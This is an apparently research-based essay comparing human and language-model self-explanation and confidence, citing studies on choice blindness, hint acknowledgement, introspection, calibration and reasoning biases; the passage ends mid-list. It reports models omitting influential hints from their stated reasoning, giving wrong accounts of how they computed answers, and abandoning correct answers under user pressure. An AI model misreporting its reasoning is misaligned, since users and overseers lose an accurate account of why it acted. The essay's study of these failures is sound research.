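In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

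In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first item that came to mind in a category, such as detergents. On average, memorising a relevant pair doubled the chance of the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports bore little relation to the real effects, since nobody reported an influence for some answers, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

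Even a correct report may be a lucky guess. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. But some people had first been shown a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

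People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted nearly the same effect as the others reported.

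That agreement between participants and outsiders is the main support for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They propose that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually causes what, much of it learned from their culture, rather than by consulting a record of how they made it. An outsider with the same theory would therefore give the same answer. On this account, people's explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

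Nisbett and Wilson point out most of the studies' weaknesses themselves. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong. The word pairs were only one influence among several, so a student who credited the brand's fame may have named a stronger one. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And the experiments show only that people often fail to report their reasons accurately when asked a few seconds or minutes later, not that they always fail.

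Studies of split-brain patients avoid some of these problems. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, and after the operation it can no longer see what the right half sees. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. His right hand then picked out a picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew that the speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, so he had to have invented the explanation. However, such patients are few, and a single case gives no error rate.

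### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows that shoppers as a group were wrong about their reasons, but not which individual shoppers were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

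People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and clearly different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the overall figure to 26% at most. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had never received.

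Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and certain as their reasons for real choices. Some of the reasons for swapped faces were based on features that only the wrong face had. Others could only have been about the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but been afraid to say so.

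Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text and then with language models. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers, and on four trials each, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the study or in a questionnaire afterwards.

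Wu tested the models in conversation. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu matter-of-factly attributed the opposite choice to it and asked for more detail. Nine of the 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

This looks far better than the human result, but the comparison favours the models, as the word-list test of false memory does, because a model has its earlier answer in front of it, while the people had no record of theirs. When Wu had the models state only the letter of their choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the letter was still in the conversation. Six models still caught nearly every misattribution. Some models therefore seem to rely on finding a contradiction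 with their earlier reasons, and others on rereading the two answers.

Wu also found a failure that is easy to confuse with choice blindness. When the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of trials. This differs from choice blindness because the models changed their answers under pressure rather than losing track of what they had chosen.

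Labelling an answer as a model's own can affect whether the model changes it. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), one model was less likely to change an earlier answer when it was shown as the model's own. This effect disappeared when the same kind of answer was credited to another model. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when no earlier answer was visible. Wu cites similar research on people, whose later choices shift towards a face they wrongly believe they preferred.

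### Hints that models leave out

Nisbett and Wilson's method can be used on language models with little change. Researchers add something irrelevant to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. They either put the right answer in the same position in every worked example in the prompt or suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted toward that position or suggestion, but their reasoning justified the new answers on other grounds.

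Those models are no longer current, but reasoning models do something similar. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omission.

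Young gave the same types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Leaving out the hint is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and training seems to affect it more than size does. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three automatic methods scored the same 10,276 responses and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

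These rates are not directly comparable with the third of Maier's participants who mentioned the swinging cord, because a reasoning model produces both its working and an answer addressed to the user, and the two can disagree. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this divergence by model, from 19.6% of hint-influenced cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The shoppers seem not to have known what influenced them, but a model that records the hint in its working and omits it from its answer had that information available, so it has not made the same mistake.

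Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Harmful hints may be more noticeable because they conflict with the rest of the puzzle, though the experiment did not test this. If so, the result would fit Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people report noticeable causes more accurately.

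### How a model adds 36 and 59

A missing hint shows that an explanation is incomplete, but researchers can show that it describes the wrong process only if they know what the process was. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a substitute network that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning and are easier to interpret. They then mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others on a given prompt, and tested the map by altering the original model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California.

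For 36 + 59, they found two routes running side by side.

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers. They produce an estimate of the total, somewhere in the low nineties.
2. Other features respond only to the final digits. They work like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the results. If the estimate narrows the total to, say, the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

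When asked to add 36 and 59, the model answered 95. When asked how it had done this, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is correct, and a schoolchild would give the same explanation, but the researchers found that the model had used a different method.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successes capture only a small part of the mechanism. The model could have done some carrying in the part they could not see. Research on other models makes this less likely, because it too has found methods unlike the schoolbook one. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, like turning the hands of a clock. Goodfire's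 *a geometric calculator* examines a model that represents numbers on several circles and solves a smaller sum on each circle at the same time. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 6 + 8 is 4.

A person who says "I carried the one" after adding on paper is probably right, because they wrote down the 15 and the carried 1 or held them in mind. Other mental processes leave no such traces. In an example Nisbett and Wilson take from the psychologist George Miller, people asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them. Claude should have given that answer too, since it had produced 95 without writing any steps.

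### Whether models can detect their own states

The addition example leaves open whether a model could report its internal states in better circumstances. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by using a technique called concept injection to plant a state in a model, then asking the model about it. An experimenter records the model's internal activity on a prompt about one word, such as bread, subtracts its average activity on prompts about other words, and adds the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. The experimenter tells the model that "thoughts" may be injected and asks whether it detects one.

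Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. Lindsey stresses that detection still usually fails, and that the model's other remarks, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishment.

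Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness more closely than a misleading message does. The experimenter forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said that it was an accident. But if the experimenter had injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. The conversation was the same in both cases and only the internal trace of an intention differed, which suggests that the model uses such traces to judge whether an answer was its own.

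Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on where in the network the concept was injected, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person correctly senses that something is unusual and then makes up an explanation of what it is.

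The signal may be less specific than it seems. At one setting, injections also led Qwen to say in 29% of responses that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain these reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. At least for these models, success on the original test may show only that they detect something odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

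Models can also carry a signal that their answers do not reveal. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a smaller Qwen model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected a concept, but its internal probabilities differed between the two cases. Better prompts brought out more of this ability, and training brings out more still. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that, after a little extra training, detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. However, a high score does not show how the model detects injections. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity grew too large could also score well.

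Detecting a planted concept is different from knowing why one chose an answer. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the second ability. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making decisions, then asked how much each consideration counted. The models reported the weights accurately. Because the weights were random, a plausible theory of how people decide would not have helped. Nisbett and Wilson found this kind of evidence lacking in people, whose reports resembled an outsider's guesses. But the models may have been drawing on facts about themselves stored during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

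### Borrowed theories and working steps

The evidence so far suggests that models without training in self-explanation often explain themselves much as people do. The shopper's praise for the knit of the stockings and the model's claim that it carried the one are both plausible theories of how such a choice or answer comes about. People and models also make these errors in similar cases, when the real cause is not one that people would normally mention.

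Both models and people borrow explanations of their own behaviour. Models learn theirs from human writing, and people learn many of theirs from other people, as Nisbett and Wilson argue. The more important difference is that a person who borrows a theory of human behaviour at least belongs to the species it describes, while a model applies it to a network that may work quite differently. When a model explains how it did addition, for example, it describes a method that many people use but that it did not use itself.

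Written reasoning is a larger difference between models and the shoppers. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons could not have produced the choice. A reasoning model writes its steps before its answer, and they can shape it. Lanham and colleagues tested how much they do by cutting short the reasoning of Claude models or inserting mistakes into it. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. If changing a step changes the answer, the step helped produce it, though the written reasoning can still leave out a hint that affected the result. The fairest human comparison would be with people who think aloud while solving a problem, rather than people who explain a choice afterwards.

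The remedies differ too. A shopper who has seen the row of stockings cannot choose again as if she had not, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups. With a model, researchers can run the same question again with the hint removed. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets models do this themselves. Models given a fact about a user that might bias them could not accurately simulate the decision they would have made without it, but they could send the question without that fact to a fresh copy of themselves and see what it decided. People can arrange to be blinded in advance, as when an orchestra auditions players behind a screen, but once they have seen the player, they have no unbiased copy of themselves to consult.

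## Overconfidence in quizzes, forecasts and judgments

People seldom sound unsure when they wrongly explain their own choices, and neither does a model that wrongly says it added two numbers by carrying the one. Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking people how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage, and comparing those percentages with the share of answers that were right. Models can also state percentages, so they can be given the same test.

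### How to measure confidence

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions, says she is 90% sure of each answer, and gets 70 right. Her calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of right answers, is off by 20 percentage points. She is overconfident because her confidence is higher than her accuracy.

The Brier score measures the error answer by answer. To calculate it, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract this from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the answers. Lower scores are better. For the woman's answers,

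Brier score = 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

If she had said 70% each time, her score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. That is the best score she can get by giving the same percentage for every answer. To improve on it, she has to be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. Suppose she says 90% for half of the answers and gets 45 of those 50 right, and says 50% for the other half and gets 25 right. She still has 70 right answers, but her Brier score falls to 0.17.

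Psychologists use the term "resolution" for this ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues therefore also report the expected calibration error in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, then average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers.

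### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard general-knowledge questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is a statistical one, in which confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose a person's confidence moves only half as far as her accuracy, and the two match at 75%. She will then claim 85% on an easy quiz where she gets 95% right, and 65% on a hard one where she gets 55% right.

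Other psychologists attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether Rome or New York is further north. The answer is Rome, so someone who reasons that warmer cities lie further south will be wrong, although that rule usually works and some confidence in it is reasonable. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two randomly drawn German cities had more inhabitants. Overconfidence almost vanished, though the same people were overconfident on an ordinary quiz. But in 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly drawn pairs of American states and still found overconfidence, especially about which state had the higher high-school graduation rate, where people did no better than chance. The choice of questions therefore seems to explain only part of human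 overconfidence.

The same doubt applies to headline figures about models. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where they got only 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. A different mix of questions would therefore have changed the nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

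One of the six sets avoids this problem. Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the person's age at death and estimate how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probability from American life tables, so trick questions and lucky guesses could not affect the result. The hard-easy effect still appeared. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when the true figure was 92%.

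The models varied greatly, however. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, became almost exactly one point more overconfident for each point of added difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The average increase for the five reasoning models was 0.17 points. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true figure of 54.2%, while the other six models averaged 66.5%, against a true figure of 52.8%.

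People become less overconfident when asked to consider why they might be wrong, and Michael and colleagues see a parallel with the reasoning models' advantage. The parallel is suggestive, but the researchers asked all the models to work through the questions step by step, so the advantage must come from something more than the chance to reflect, such as the reasoning models' training or size.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) with human results from Moore and Healy (2008). The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The questions from the human study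 were not available, so part of this difference may come from using different questions.

Xu and colleagues also reduced overconfidence by asking the model how many of ten questions it could answer and having it answer them in a separate conversation. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 87% when it gave answers and confidence ratings together, but it got 31% right. When it gave the estimate separately, it predicted 25% and got 36% right. Having the answer in the same conversation seems to have inflated its confidence, though Xu and colleagues do not know why. On easy questions, the method sometimes made models underconfident.

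### People and models on the same tasks

Human data borrowed from other studies can't show whether people and models err on the same questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, run between late 2023 and March 2025, in which people and models did the same tasks.

In one of the two forecasting tasks, 502 people predicted American football results over ten weeks. They got 60.6% right and estimated that they had got 58.7% right. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. In the other task, 106 people predicted nine Oscar winners. They expected to get 4.29 right on average and got 3.65. ChatGPT-3.5 expected 5.83 and got 5.20, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra expected 6.13 and got 6.13. The models made few forecasts (each did the football task only once a week), so small differences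 between them are unreliable.

In the other three tasks, people and models estimated their number of right answers before and after the task. In a drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to name each of 20 quick sketches. In a trivia quiz, 110 people said whether 22 obscure figures were higher or lower than a given number. Another 110 answered 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, using data that nobody could look up. Cash and colleagues ran each model 30 times on the drawings and 100 times on each quiz, using newer versions as they appeared. The table gives the number of right answers, followed in brackets by the estimates before and after the task.

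| | Drawings (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University quiz (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 (13.1, 12.9) | 11.5 (11.2, 9.7) | 15.5 (18.0, 16.7) |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 (13.2, 16.1) | 13.8 (17.1, 17.2) | 16.3 (22.7, 22.9) |
| Gemini | 0.9 (10.0, 14.4) | 9.8 (14.8, 16.5) | 16.7 (17.8, 20.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2 (14.1, 15.1) | 19.3 (18.9, 20.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2 (14.8, 13.7) | 14.1 (18.0, 17.5) |

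Neither people nor the models were consistently better calibrated. In both quizzes, Claude Sonnet estimated its scores more accurately than people estimated theirs, but ChatGPT's estimates were much less accurate in the university quiz. Both people and models were usually overconfident, though Sonnet mostly underestimated itself.

The results for resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, differ from the averages. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, but it tended to be more confident in the few answers it got right. Its resolution was 0.74, against 0.79 for people. On the trivia quiz, Sonnet scored 0.65 and people scored 0.50, which means people's confidence in an answer was unrelated to whether it was right.

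On the test of inputs, whether people and models share this error depends on the subject. People and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same drawings, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between people and the four models were close to zero on the trivia quiz and between 0.51 and 0.67 on the university quiz. The subject probably matters because an ambiguous sketch looks much the same to people and models and so misleads both, whereas they bring different knowledge to a question about baseball records.

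### Noticing that one has done badly

Gemini's performance on the drawings was the most striking failure. It predicted that it would recognise ten, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Before its first estimate it had tried five practice drawings and received the correct answers, which should have given it reason to predict a lower score.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an announcement of the research, describes a typical person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and afterwards estimates 16. It says that only the humans seemed able to adjust in this way, which is too strong, because Claude Haiku's estimates also moved closer to its scores in both quizzes, and Sonnet's did so in one. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates tended to get worse.

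The human record is also mixed. People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, which helped when they had started too high. On the trivia quiz, though, they had started about right, and they ended up expecting 9.7 correct answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be a general loss of confidence after struggling with a task. The drawing game offers better evidence of insight. The average estimate fell by only 0.2 drawings, but the typical distance between a person's estimate and score shrank from 2.95 to 2.36, so individuals must have adjusted in different directions.

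Neither the people nor the models learned their scores before making the second estimate, so the experiment tested whether they could judge from the attempt itself how well they had done. Cash and colleagues suggest that people have an advantage because they can feel themselves struggling to recall something. On the drawings, ChatGPT may have just averaged its earlier confidence ratings. All 20 were in the conversation by the end, and averaging ratings of about 80% would produce a claim of 16 out of 20. If it did this, it was repeating its earlier overconfidence instead of reviewing its answers.

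### Three things called confidence

Studies of models use "confidence" to mean at least three different quantities. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes much of the conflict between findings to differences in how researchers measure confidence.

- Token probability: the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, which users normally never see.
- Stated percentage: a figure such as "90%" that the model writes when someone asks.
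- Tone: how sure the wording sounds, from "I think" to "definitely".

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ for the same answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* describes a test of older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 2,487 medical examination questions. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. But their token probabilities were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones, and when an answer was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o likewise stated high confidence in 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

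Token probabilities have also looked informative in forecasting. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) measured the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to two versions of a study's summary. Models were more often right when this difference was large, just as human experts were more often right when they felt more confident.

Stated percentages are sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found a slight advantage for stated percentages in GPT-4o and two Llama models, which had reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

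Stated percentages can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

Training on human preferences can make the three diverge. Next-word training favours probabilities that match real frequencies, as Kalai and colleagues argued. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers that this network rates highly. If raters prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the model earns the highest rating by giving the preferred answer every time rather than 70% of the time, although developers usually limit how far it can drift from its earlier behaviour. This incentive would help explain why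 GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Raters see both the confidence percentage a model states and how confident it sounds. Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer assurance, training may teach models to express more of it. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported some direct evidence for this in 2024: the networks used to rate answers gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training could therefore make a model sound surer without changing what it knows. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* accordingly suggests that models may partly fail to communicate their uncertainty, rather than simply lack any sense of it.

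Tone matters because users see a model's wording but not its probabilities. In research announced by UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate models' answers are, and that they judge accuracy better when the wording expresses uncertainty.

### Judging news sources

Many judgments, unlike quiz questions, have no answer key. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) examines one such judgment, whether a news site is reliable. The study is relevant to the test of cause because it compares how people and models reach their verdicts, though it did not measure confidence.

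Six models from 2024 and 2025 rated the reliability of 2,286 English-language sites from the text of their homepages. The researchers compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff apply fixed standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of the sites it rated reliable. The models also wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others.

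Some models did nearly as well without seeing the site. On a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. Loru and colleagues ask whether the models were evaluating anything or only recalling associations from training. But people also judge a familiar newspaper by its name, so reliance on reputation does not by itself distinguish models from people.

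The comparison with people was much smaller. Loru and colleagues describe it in detail in an earlier version of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment*. Fifty Italian speakers each judged six sites from a pool of 31, and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same pool. Both the people and the model chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict.

Gemini agreed with people about the sites they thought unreliable, but rejected about 80% of those they thought reliable. Its verdicts were also closer to NewsGuard's expert ratings, which people's verdicts matched no better than chance. Both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. Gemini consistently placed openness about ownership in its top three, while people often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

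Loru and colleagues conclude that the models replace reasoning in context with statistical association, but their experiment shows only that people and one model endorse different standards. It does not show what produced either side's verdicts. The people relied partly on tone and polish, whereas Gemini favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. Both the people and Gemini chose their criteria before they saw any site, and, as with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the reasons people list may not be the ones that move them.

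### Whether models can withhold an answer

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of Loru's co-authors, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model "cannot know when it is 'hallucinating'" because it cannot represent truth. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) propose seven divides between humans and models, one of which is that models have "forced confidence" in place of human self-monitoring. If this were right, models would have to answer every question or withhold answers regardless of whether they knew them.

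Current models do withhold answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Unlike most benchmarks, it deducts a point for each wrong answer. A right answer adds a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate is 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, so when they did not give the right answer, they almost always declined or gave a partial answer.

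The rate has fallen quickly. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But removing them lowered most models' scores, so it does not explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

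A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model declines the right questions. On the version of the test that Artificial Analysis used before October 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The net score is more informative because a model must also answer correctly to do well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 points and 79% of questions right, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, nearly the same as the 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier. But Opus 4.5 got only 43% of questions right and about a third wrong, almost three times the share that Fable 5.2 got wrong.

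Only measures of confidence can provide evidence that models can tell which answers to withhold. On the life-expectancy questions, the stated confidence of the five reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with their true chance of being right. However, these were 2025 models on an unusually regular task. The same ability was poor on the university quiz, where no model scored above 0.58 for resolution and people scored 0.52.

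Quattrociocchi could reply that a model that declines a question is still not checking its answer against the world. The answer to Marcus applies here too, since people also rely on indirect signs of what they know. Cash and colleagues mention one such sign, how easily an answer comes to mind, which can be misleading.

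## Logic puzzles and riddles in which familiarity misleads

People tend to trust answers that come to mind easily. Psychologists have designed logic puzzles that exploit this, in which the easy answer fits what people believe about the world but doesn't follow from the information given. Language models learn from text written by people who hold those beliefs, so they may well make the same mistakes.

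### Belief bias and Wason's cards

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the premises, supposing they were true, would guarantee the conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a valid one:

> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

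People are tempted to reject the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" because whales don't walk, although the argument is valid and only its first premise is false. People also accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Psychologists call both errors belief bias.

Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, is harder. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, but turning over the 3 doesn't help because the rule allows any letter on its back. *Evaluation of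 Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of people get abstract versions like this one right.

People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one, even though the problem has the same logical form. Suppose each card stands for a customer in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. When the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16".

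Researchers disagree about the reason. One theory is that evolution gave people a special ability to reason about social rules. Wason first attributed the error on abstract cards to confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that would support the rule. Jonathan Evans later proposed matching bias, in which people choose the cards that the rule mentions. Adding "not" to the rule helps separate these two explanations. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, the 3 card can only break it, so someone looking for support should avoid that card. The results favour matching bias, because people still tend to choose D and 3, which is now the right answer.

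### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models three kinds of problem. They wrote new problems that followed existing designs, to reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data.

- Simple inferences: given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles".
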